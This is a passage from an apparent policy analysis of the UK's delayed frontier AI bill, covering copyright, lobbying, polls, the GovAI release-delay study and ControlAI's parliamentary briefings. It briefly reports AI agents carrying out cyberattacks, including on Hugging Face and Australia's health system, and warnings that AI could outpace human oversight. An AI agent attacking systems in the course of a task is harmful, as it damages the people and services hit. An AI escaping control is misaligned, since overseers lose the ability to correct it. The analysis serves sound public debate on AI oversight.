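The copyright dispute explains the June 2025 decision but very little before it. The bill that ministers failed to introduce in 2024 was about testing, and they could have passed it without deciding anything about training data. If the dispute was still unresolved in spring 2026, it may also have kept the larger bill out of the King's Speech, because ministers had tied the two subjects together. In 2025 ministers had used copyright as a reason to write a bigger bill, but by autumn 2026 Narayan was citing it as a reason to do without one. That change makes it hard to believe that the government wanted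 to legislate and was prevented by copyright.

Critics are quickest to blame company lobbying, but this explanation has the least direct evidence. Holmes said that the government had sided with large technology firms. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, accused DSIT of being beholden to them, in a post that Ball quotes. Neither linked a particular delay to a particular company. Companies did have access to ministers. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the weekend before he told MPs that international principles should come first. The office said that he pressed them on the risks, and did not mention either of them advising him against a bill.

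Companies also supplied some of the figures used in the debate. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which estimated that taking five years longer to roll out AI would cost more than £150 billion. That estimate concerns the spread of AI through the whole economy and is almost no guide to the cost of testing a few models before release. It may still have helped to make any regulation sound expensive, especially to ministers who already feared losing investment. The best-documented lobbying of the period came from publishers and artists, who wanted stricter rules for AI companies and whose success helped to delay the safety bill by a year.

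A shortage of parliamentary time is a weak explanation for the early delays. The session that opened in July 2024 was unusually long, and the government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, five months after Kyle had put off the AI bill to the next session. A large and contested bill introduced that late might well have run out of time, so Kyle's decision to wait made some sense. But when the next session came, ministers chose to use its limited time for other bills.

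Ministerial turnover can't explain the delays before September 2025, because Kyle ran DSIT throughout them, including the switch to a broader bill, and he wanted the bill. Turnover is a better explanation for what happened after he left. Kendall had not made the promise, and the official language became more distant within weeks of her arrival. Burnham then broke up the department that had been preparing the bill. Still, some of the people involved stayed. Vallance answered for the government on AI legislation in 2025, appeared beside Kendall when she gave evidence in March 2026 (Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026), and now chairs the Taskforce. Narayan was AI minister under both prime ministers. Between them they knew the bill's history as well as anybody, so the government can't have simply forgotten it.

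The government never published an agreed text, so the lack of one is consistent with every delay, but it may be a result of the other causes. Officials cannot finish a bill while ministers disagree about what it is for. The two sources in the Guardian's February 2025 story disagreed about how far the work had got. If a bill was ready before Christmas, the government had only to decide to introduce it. If there were no firm proposals, Kyle had promised in November to legislate within a year on something his department had not worked out.

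Two events from 2026 suggest that drafting was not the main obstacle by then. The UK had not signed a Finnish-led declaration that called for human control of AI and mandatory testing before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Signing required neither parliamentary time nor a draft bill, so a lack of either could not have stopped ministers, though they may have objected to the wording or the other signatories. Then in October, within three months of taking office, Burnham's government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it powers over AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Officials could evidently write rules for AI developers quickly once ministers had asked for them.

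## Arguments against the delay and the replies to them

By late 2026 the lack of a frontier AI bill was mostly a political choice. Campaigners for a bill argue mainly from Labour's promise and the dangers of the models, while ministers and other critics focus on what a British law could achieve and what it might cost, so the two sides often don't answer each other's arguments.

### Labour's promise

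In September 2025, Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued that Labour had promised a law and not produced one. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), she recalled that Peter Kyle had also promised, in July 2024, to launch a consultation "shortly". When she asked for a date, she got a general statement about well-designed regulation. She also noticed that when Lord Vallance said in summer 2025 that the government remained committed to AI legislation, he was repeating Kyle's assurance of a year earlier word for word.

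Ministers don't deny the promise. AI minister Kanishka Narayan has replied that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", which amounts to saying that a promise is not enough to justify a law. That is fair up to a point, because governments do drop manifesto commitments when circumstances change, and an Act that achieved nothing would waste Parliament's time. But by ministers' own account, the dangers that led Labour to make this promise have grown since 2024. Most of the developers were already American in 2024, so their location is not a new reason for delay. Still, the promise leaves open what the bill should contain, and a very weak bill could fulfil it.

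### Access that companies can withdraw

Ritchie thinks a voluntary system could work well in good times and "then fail when we need it most". Developers can stop showing their models to the AI Security Institute, and Ritchie expects them to have more reason to do so as the models become more dangerous. At the moment they get a free expert check of their products. But if the Institute warns a company about a new danger and the company releases the model anyway, somebody harmed by it could use the warning in a negligence claim, so the company's lawyers might prefer not to ask for a check.

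The government can point out that the Institute has tested dozens of models by agreement, and that Narayan recovered the Institute's access to American models in October 2026 without a law. Campaigners can point out that the Institute had lost that access in September 2026, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before government testers had seen it.

The events of 2025 and 2026 show that access to models can fail, but not because companies fear being sued, which is the reason Ritchie gives. In September the pressure came from the White House, and nobody has named a company that refused a test out of that fear. A legal duty to accept testing would deal with the fear quite well, since no company could avoid a warning by declining the test. It would help less against an American government that wanted to keep the models to itself.

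### Dangers that were hypothetical in 2024

Ritchie accepts that the case for regulation in 2024 relied heavily on what AI might one day do. The best systems then could just about search the web on their own. Two years later Anthropic's Mythos was finding thousands of software flaws, and the company's executives decided which businesses could use it first to prepare their defences. The Institute had access to the model, but the British government had no formal say in that decision.

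In late November 2026, the Institute's directors gave Burnham a broader warning that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read the passage to MPs, according to the transcript published by Byrne. He added that people in the AI companies had also told the government that intervention was needed.

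Andrew Orlowski, a longstanding critic of such warnings, thinks politicians have frightened themselves with science fiction. In spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), he argues that the godlike AI they fear does not exist and may never do so. He compares talk of a "tipping point" to the language of climate campaigners, and says it serves to justify emergency action and laws that nobody has properly examined.

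Orlowski's doubts are strongest on superintelligence, since even the Institute is unsure how far AI can go in building its own successors. They are much weaker against a bill on testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the case for examining such systems before release does not depend on superintelligence. His worry about scrutiny is also a reason to introduce an ordinary bill soon, because both Houses would have months to examine it. They would not have that time if ministers had to rush out a law after a disaster.

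Some of the alarming evidence supports a bill less strongly than it seems to. Burnham told MPs that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen sharply in November, but criminals may be using models that anyone can download, and a British test could not get those withdrawn. Investigators were still looking into the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions when he said that AI tools had probably enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Ritchie quotes AI executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but these are guesses. Ritchie argues that the executives believe their estimates and carry on, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them, whatever the true odds.

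### What sector regulators cannot reach

The government usually answers that Britain already regulates AI. Baroness Lloyd, whom Ritchie quotes, said that AI is "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors".

After cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026, including one by an OpenAI agent on Australia's public health system, Michael Birtwistle argued that only the companies that develop and deploy such agents can be responsible, because only they could have changed the outcome (Breese 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). Birtwistle works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies the social effects of data and AI. If an agent attacked a British hospital, health regulators could ask about the hospital's security, but none of them supervises the company that built the agent. A court could not punish the agent either. James Arnott, a partner at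 Pinsent Masons, said of the Australian attack that AI agents appear incapable of being liable for fraud, for example (quoted in Breese 2026).

The lawyer John Buyers went through the laws that might apply, including the rules on medical devices and financial services, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general law on emergencies. He found "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

The Information Commissioner's Office is one existing regulator that does have power over the developers. It enforces data protection law, which covers the personal information that companies use to train their models, but it doesn't check whether a model could help someone build a weapon. This gap is the campaigners' strongest argument, and ministers hardly dispute it. When Vallance said in 2025 that existing regulators should oversee the "vast majority" of AI systems, he left room for a small group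 that they would not oversee.

### Whether clear rules help business

In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), Imogen Parker, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that regulation would help companies to sell AI. People need to know AI is "safe before sale" before they will trust it, she argues, and this trust would let organisations use it more widely. The Tony Blair Institute, which is much keener on rapid adoption, shares part of this concern. Its paper *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports a poll with Ipsos in which 38% of people gave lack of trust as a barrier to using AI. About twice as many people saw AI as a risk to the economy as saw it as an opportunity. Margetts and Mökander (2025), in *New report calls for decisive government action*, write that the paper warned that a lack of trust would undermine the government's growth plans.

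Ritchie also draws a comparison with the banks before 2008. Regulating them lightly looked good for growth until it emerged that they had taken risks the country could not afford. Similarly, if public services come to depend on a few companies' models, a hidden fault in one model could affect many services.

Ministers can reply that investors seem content. City AM cited a Barclays survey in which 62% of executives considered the UK a more attractive base than Europe, when the EU had an AI law and Britain did not. That comparison covers everything from taxes to language, so it is weak evidence about AI rules in particular.

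The evidence for legislation is not much better. People say they would trust AI more if laws governed it, but nobody has shown that they would use it more, or that testing a few frontier models would reassure someone worried about a chatbot at the doctor's surgery. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) contrasts British hesitation with "decisive" policy in Brussels and Washington. Washington is an odd example for a group that wants legislation, because *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the federal government as actively opposing attempts by US states to regulate frontier AI.

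The more convincing business argument against the delay is that it prolongs uncertainty, which City AM called one of the biggest drags on growth. A company deciding whether to open a laboratory in London has had to allow for a law that ministers repeatedly promised but never described. But ministers could also end that uncertainty by ruling a law out, as Jonathan Reynolds partly did in December 2026 when he rejected mandatory independent tests.

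### What the public wants

Polls have repeatedly found large majorities in favour of AI regulation. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release (TIME, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*). The Ada Lovelace Institute found 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers (CIR Magazine, *Public support independent AI regulation*). A poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material, found that four in five adults wanted companies to test AI products for harms before release (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*).

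These questions are easy to say yes to, because few people will tell a pollster that companies should be free to release unsafe products. City AM quoted YouGov results in which 96% wanted audits of powerful systems and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe ones. Agreement that high suggests that the questions did not make people consider any trade-offs.

Polls that ask people to choose between two policies are more informative. In *UK Compass* (2026), a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights using data collected by YouGov, 85% wanted stronger laws and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. Respondents were almost evenly split on sharing patient data with technology companies, so they did not favour strict rules on everything, which makes their clear preference on safety laws more believable. According to the project's summary page, *UK AI Compass*, 78% supported giving real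 powers to the AI Security Institute or something like it.

The research organisation NatCen ran the survey with the best sampling, using a panel recruited by random selection, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, but it asked a slightly different question. The journalist Elizabeth Greenberg, in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI*, reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. *UK Compass* later described this as a rise in support for regulation. That claim goes further than the survey question, because somebody can feel reassured by a law without thinking it necessary.

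| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatCen, for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | November 2024; 3,513 UK residents | Whether laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% yes |
| YouGov, for ControlAI | Published February 2025 | A law making developers prove systems safe before release | 87% in favour |
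| YouGov, for ControlAI | Published February 2025 | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Ipsos, for the Tony Blair Institute | 30 May to 4 June 2025; 3,727 UK adults | Whether AI is a risk or an opportunity for the economy | 39% risk, 20% opportunity |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Published December 2025; nationally representative | An independent regulator with enforcement powers | 89% in favour |
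| YouGov, for Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights | December 2025; 2,911 UK adults | Stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, or voluntary industry guidelines | 85% laws, 10% guidelines |
| Poll for the Internet Watch Foundation | Published March 2026; UK adults | Rules to make AI safe by design, with mandatory testing for harms before release | Four in five in favour |

Most of the polls' sponsors already wanted stricter rules when they commissioned them. A different sponsor can get a different headline, as happened with copyright. Advanced Television's *British voters back AI-friendly copyright reform* (2026) reports research that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, commissioned. In the *UK AI Compass* results, by contrast, 70% said that companies must get creators' permission and pay them when training AI on their work.

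On safety, though, different pollsters using different questions all found clear majorities for regulation, and it would be unreasonable to attribute that to wording alone. *UK Compass* also cites polling in which 89% put safety ahead of speed, even if development slowed. Ministers, however, fear that Britain might get new models late or not at all, and none of the questions in the table covers that risk.

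Ministers have not treated these polls as a reason to act. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the Ada Lovelace Institute published its 89% figure a day after the technology minister in effect dismissed an overarching AI bill. Ministers may doubt that AI decides votes. Ritchie thinks it will by 2029, and argues that a bill could appeal to both Reform UK and Green supporters. In the *UK Compass* survey, people who had left Labour were more worried about AI than those who had stayed, but people unhappy with the government may worry more about most things. In the same survey, 80% of respondents distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so ministers could not count on much gratitude for a bill.

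### Late and missing models

Some critics fear that developers would release their models late in Britain, or not at all, if they had to meet British rules first. Smith writes that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs the best foreign models quickly for its businesses and cyber defences. Smith says regulation is already delaying access, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

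Both figures are correct. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers compared each model's EU and UK releases with its US release, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference. The UK's 7% comes to about 26 models. Across both markets, the researchers listed 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages.

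The regulation in question was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Britain already has that law and would keep it with or without a frontier AI bill. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act, a closer comparison, had delayed any model. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models only took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the study's data had ended, so it is too early to treat the Act as harmless.

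The percentage of releases delayed also gives a minor model the same weight as the best one available. GovAI found that Britain had never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, although developers there could build on it from the start. Meta was the company most likely to hold models back, doing so with about 15% of its UK releases. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model reached Britain or the EU late in the first five months of 2026.

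GovAI suggested that American national security policy might now be a bigger obstacle than European regulation. The White House's intervention in September 2026, after the study, supports this.

John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the UK had fewer delays because the EU enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. A British testing law with a short deadline and clear instructions would therefore probably cause less delay than one that left companies unsure what it required, though the study does not show that it would cause none.

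### Divergence from Washington

British rules that differ from American ones could also harm Britain's trade with the United States, since nearly every company that a frontier AI bill would cover is American. A US government that objects when its own states regulate these companies would probably object to Britain doing so, and could raise the matter in talks about tariffs or investment.

This argument was stronger in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation, than it is now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released, which the paper says would in effect formalise what the Trump administration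 already does. None of the three is law, but the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. A British duty to submit models for testing would no longer seem particularly unusual in Washington.

There is no public evidence that America has threatened to punish Britain for such a law, so the size of the risk is guesswork. It surely depends on what the law requires. In September the White House wanted its own agencies to examine models first, and a British Act that let them go first would cause less friction than one that demanded earlier access or a separate licence.

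### Law that fits the technology badly

Eleanor Lightbody of the AI company Luminance warned in 2024 that a single set of rules would soon be out of date. European experience gives this some support. After the release of ChatGPT, EU lawmakers "scrambled to modify" their AI Act, which had not yet passed, to cover models like it, according to CSIS. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training have also become dated, because developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer.

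Ritchie's proposal avoids some of this because it would enforce the principles that companies accepted at Seoul, which let them choose their own methods. A duty to let the AI Security Institute examine a model would also remain useful as AI changes, since the Institute could update its tests without going back to Parliament. The warning is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an Act, but a poor one for having no Act, because AI shows no sign of stabilising and ministers have not said what they need to learn before they can legislate.

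### Developers outside Britain

Reynolds objects that no single country could pass a law requiring independent tests. This objection is more about a country's power than the law's design. Ritchie describes a harsher version, in which Britain should accept a subordinate role and remove every barrier to the best models. On this view, a British ban would not keep out a pandemic that an American model had helped to start, but access to the model might at least help British scientists find a cure sooner.

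Ritchie replies that this works only where defending is easier than attacking. Someone who makes a virus that fails can try again, while a vaccine has to work quickly. It also does not apply to harms that a British ban could largely prevent, such as those from a chatbot that is unsafe for children.

Ritchie's reply works less well for cybersecurity. Smith points out that a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, was found in October 2026 with OpenAI's tools. Defenders need the newest models to find such flaws before attackers do, so Reynolds has good reason to worry about losing access. A short test would threaten that access much less than a long approval process would.

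Ritchie also thinks that a British regulator would give the government more to bargain with internationally. That is plausible but untested. Ritchie's example of British leadership is the Bletchley summit, which produced no law.

Burnham's alternative is to seek agreement with other countries first. According to the Prime Minister's Office, his four principles for the planned Manchester Compact include openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. A frontier AI bill would probably contain much the same. If the Compact is to bind companies as well as governments, each country will have to put it into its own law, so Britain will need the bill anyway. Waiting makes sense if other countries are likely to agree soon on something different, but less so if ministers already know what rules they want.

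### Narayan's claim that Britain has banned superintelligence

At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan went further than his colleagues and said that the UK had already, in effect, banned superintelligence. He cited the shortage of energy and data centres, as well as copyright law, which he said made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the kind companies build today. By that reasoning, a new law would add nothing. Breese notes that this would have made Britain the first country with such a ban.

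*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, and that the government had replied that a ban was not the right approach. Narayan did not explain why a ban would then be welcome as a side effect of copyright law.

Buyers told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". Buyers thought Narayan was describing the difficulty and expense of licensing the enormous amount of text that a frontier model needs. That obstacle is real and may well keep companies from training such models in Britain. But it is generally up to copyright owners to enforce the law. They could decide not to sue or agree on a price without the public having any say, and they have no reason to ask whether the model is dangerous.

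The courts have not settled the matter either. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, knew of no leading case on training AI with protected works. The closest was Getty Images' case against Stability AI, but Getty dropped its complaint about training before judgment, so the High Court did not rule on it. The court rejected Getty's claim of secondary infringement because the model did not store the copyrighted works. On that reasoning, copyright would do little to keep a model trained in California out of Britain.

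Narayan's point about infrastructure is weaker still. Schmid said that superintelligence has no legal definition, and nobody agrees on how much computing power it would take, so there is no known threshold that Britain falls below. Narayan put the country's data centre capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. His government's estimate for autumn 2024 was already 1.6 gigawatts, and official projections for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3. He also said he wanted more capacity so that Britain could develop some advanced AI of its own. In 2025 the government had also planned to relax the copyright rules on AI training. If ministers achieved both aims, they would remove the two obstacles Narayan relied on.

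Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would answer only people who want to stop companies building superintelligence in Britain. Labour's manifesto promised to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, and those companies train most of them abroad and sell them to British users. According to the magazine spiked, by early December Narayan was "incredibly worried" that AI could lead to human extinction. That worry is consistent with his claim about British law, since the danger could come from another country. But neither British copyright law nor a shortage of British data centres would stop a company abroad from building superintelligence.

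## How campaigners and think tanks built support in Parliament

Few MPs or peers knew enough about frontier AI to weigh these arguments until somebody explained them. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small jobs such as help with a speech. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. A small group offering a free explanation could therefore get a hearing.

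### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for politicians already interested in AI, but this was slow, so the group started writing to people who had shown no interest. It kept following up with those who did not answer. Each politician who accepted got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two members of staff, who then asked for introductions to colleagues.

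Staff tried to make a case that did not depend on their own authority. They handed politicians a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the signatories' names. They brought polls and newspaper articles to show that voters cared. They also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must pass safety checks before use.

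Some politicians suspected that the executives were exaggerating to attract investment. Staff replied that scientists with no stake in the companies had given the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. A parliamentary staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One politician was confident that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous.

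These were one-sided meetings with people who had little background to test what they heard. But several politicians told García Martínez that they welcomed hearing about the risks of AI, and that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits.

### The statement and who signed it

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asked the politician to support a four-sentence statement. It first reports the experts' warning about extinction, then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends by urging the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

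The statement does not mention the AI Security Institute, testing, licences or a ban. It only repeats what others have said about extinction. A politician could sign it just because they thought Labour should keep its word. This helps explain why it was signed by both Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who wants mandatory testing, and Viscount Camrose, a Conservative who had been AI minister in a government that chose not to legislate.

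About a third of the politicians briefed by mid-May 2025 had agreed to sign, which would be a little over 20 people. The total passed 100 in December, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (posting as Andrea, 2026), put it at over 110 by January 2026. It was 125 by 5 May, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by two members of Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. Growth then seems to have slowed, as Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still put the number at "more than 125" at the end of July.

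Miotti reported that ControlAI had briefed over 200 politicians by January 2026, but about 50 of them were in Canada and Germany. The remaining 150 or so were in the UK, which matches the figure on ControlAI's page about its British work. By May, it had held more than 160 meetings with UK politicians.

The success rate also improved, from one in three to nearly one in two. The later figure counts only people who did not support the campaign before meeting ControlAI. If about half of 160 meetings produced a new supporter, more than 40 of the 125 supporters must have signed in some other way, for instance by replying to an email.

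### Constituents' letters and press coverage

Miotti also reports that constituents sent politicians over 160,000 messages, but this figure combines Britain and the United States. ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, so nearly all of the messages must have gone to American politicians. In Britain, the briefings mattered far more than the emails, which lgonza estimates accounted directly for perhaps five to ten signatures.

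ControlAI says its work led to 18 media articles in its first year or so, and to 14 videos with online creators who had over 20 million subscribers between them. Not all of those subscribers will have watched the videos, and many presumably live outside Britain. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry have endorsed its campaign. The coverage also helped in private meetings, where García Martínez found politicians often asked to keep the articles.

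PauseAI UK got a more specific result from the press with its open letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter made a factual complaint that journalists could check and a company had to answer, whereas companies can ignore general warnings about extinction much more easily.

Sympathetic MPs also wrote articles. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), the Liberal Democrat Sarah Olney called for a statutory AI Security Institute with regulatory powers. Three months later, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), the Labour MP Alex Sobel asked his party to keep its manifesto promise and blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. Sobel went much further in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* (July 2026).

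### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI says in its *2025 Impact report* that it "sparked" two House of Lords debates on superintelligence, held on 8 and 29 January 2026.

The first debate offers some support for this. In the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These demands are very close to ControlAI's programme. But the same peer described a lifelong interest in the subject and recalled first speaking about it as a hereditary peer in their twenties. ControlAI may have helped bring about the debate and sharpen its demands, but it did not create the concern.

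In the second debate, a Labour peer warned of "huge risks" from superintelligent AI but sympathised with ministers who did not want to over-regulate a growing industry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

The following week Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, asked the government when it expected superintelligence and what it would mean for Britain. Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). His mention of national security partly met ControlAI's demand that ministers call superintelligence a national security threat.

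### The Westminster Hall debate of December 2025

The Commons had held its own debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can question a minister but cannot vote on the subject. PauseAI UK (2026) told a parliamentary committee that it had helped organise the debate. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who secured it, thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping with preparation and urged every MP to read the group's briefing, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025). ControlAI staff watched from the public gallery.

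Twenty MPs spoke in about 90 minutes, including those who made only short interventions. Ten were Labour, four independent and three Liberal Democrat, with one each from the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the Democratic Unionist Party. Four of them asked outright for an AI bill:

- Mohamed wanted a bill that the parties would prepare together, and said the Institute relied on companies' goodwill.
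- Dodds asked for a timetable, mandatory evaluation of frontier models before release and more openness from companies about safety. She doubted that companies were keeping their international promises.
- Shockat Adam, an independent, wanted a stronger statutory remit for the Institute and a return to the wider safety work that it had dropped with its change of name.
- Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, asked when the bill would arrive and proposed an international AI safety agency with its headquarters in Britain.

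Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wanted superintelligence banned worldwide until scientists broadly agreed that it could be controlled. He asked ministers to organise another summit like the one at Bletchley, because he thought later summits had put growth ahead of safety.

Others were more doubtful. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared regulating AI to regulating a wheel instead of the car, and wanted rules on how people use AI. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, said he had worked with a local company to build an AI version of himself to answer constituents. It became much less useful when he tightened its safeguards, and he eventually shut it down. He concluded that businesses need room to experiment, within proportionate rules.

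Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said that Labour had repeatedly put off its promised regulation and that the uncertainty was harming investment. But he did not ask for the bill, and he warned against copying the European Union. He also called it naive, at best, to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave Dodds no date, saying the government did not speculate about legislation and would tell Parliament about the timing of any consultation. He pointed instead to existing regulators and the Institute's tests. But he did say that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, would look at what more the government could do about the risks of chatbots.

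Many of the MPs had also talked about chatbots, along with deepfakes, novelists' incomes, schools and sign language. The title "AI safety" was broad enough to attract a good attendance, but it also let the minister spend most of his time on subjects other than frontier models. PauseAI UK had got the request for a bill on the record, with support from several parties, but the MPs formally agreed only that they had considered AI safety.

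### Giving MPs the text of a law

Most backbenchers cannot draft a bill, so campaigners offered them text that was already written. ControlAI advertised its draft bill online and invited parliamentarians to introduce it. Sobel did so on 8 September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law.

Sobel had already tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with advice from ControlAI. PauseAI UK also suggested amendments to the bill and attached the exact wording to its written evidence so that an MP could use it straight away.

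Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to back it. Stan reports that 15 former ministers signed the letter, as did Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Burnham plans a G20 agreement on AI safety principles rather than a ban.

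### What the research bodies wanted instead

The think tanks with a documented position on the bill or the Institute asked for less drastic measures than ControlAI did, and mostly for different reasons.

The Ada Lovelace Institute is concerned with AI that people already encounter, as well as frontier models. It has argued that AI should be proven safe before it is sold, and has pointed to public support for an independent regulator. In October 2025, its associate director for law and policy, Michael Birtwistle, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers.

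The Centre for Long-Term Resilience focuses more on preparing for emergencies. In August 2023, before the Bletchley summit and Labour's pledge, it and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published a paper that found Britain "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. The two centres recommended a system in which developers would report on their models to regulators and share information. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2025 proposals for emergency powers build on the same idea.

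The Tony Blair Institute was the keenest of the three on rapid AI adoption. It wanted the AI Security Institute to have a founding Act but, unlike Olney and ControlAI, did not want it to become a regulator.

| Organisation | Main demand | Role for the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules now, and a ban on superintelligence | Regulator, in its licensing plan |
| PauseAI UK | A pause in frontier AI development; in the meantime, better incident reporting | Receives reports of AI failures in essential services |
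| Ada Lovelace Institute | Proof of safety before sale, and an independent regulator | No specific demand |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Incident reporting and emergency powers | No specific demand |
| Tony Blair Institute | Duties on risk management and reporting | Independent statutory body that does not regulate |

None of the think tanks' proposals depends on superintelligence being possible. A minister who considers extinction far-fetched could still accept the case for reporting incidents or for giving the Institute its own Act. To accept ControlAI's main demand, however, a minister would have to take a side on a question on which experts disagree.

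Campaigners and MPs nevertheless used the think tanks' work. Dodds cited the NatCen survey on whether regulation would make people more comfortable with AI, and PauseAI UK quoted the 2023 resilience paper in its evidence to MPs.

### The MPs and peers who took up the issue

The table lists the politicians who did most in public, or whose names the campaign used most.

| Party | Politician | What they did or asked for |
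|---|---|---|
| Labour | Alex Sobel MP | Introduced the superintelligence bill |
| Labour | Anneliese Dodds MP | Signed ControlAI's statement; asked for mandatory testing before release |
| Labour | Dame Chi Onwurah MP | Pressed ministers about the bill as chair of the Commons Science Committee |
| Labour | Baroness Berger | Leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords |
| Conservative | Lord Holmes | Introduced his own AI bill |
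| Conservative | Sir John Whittingdale MP, Sir Desmond Swayne MP, Viscount Camrose | Signed ControlAI's statement |
| Liberal Democrat | Sarah Olney MP | Asked for a statutory Institute with regulatory powers |
| Liberal Democrat | Victoria Collins MP | Asked for an AI bill and an international safety agency |
| Liberal Democrat | Lord Clement-Jones | Signed ControlAI's statement |
| Plaid Cymru | Ben Lake MP | Signed the statement; asked for a global prohibition on superintelligence |
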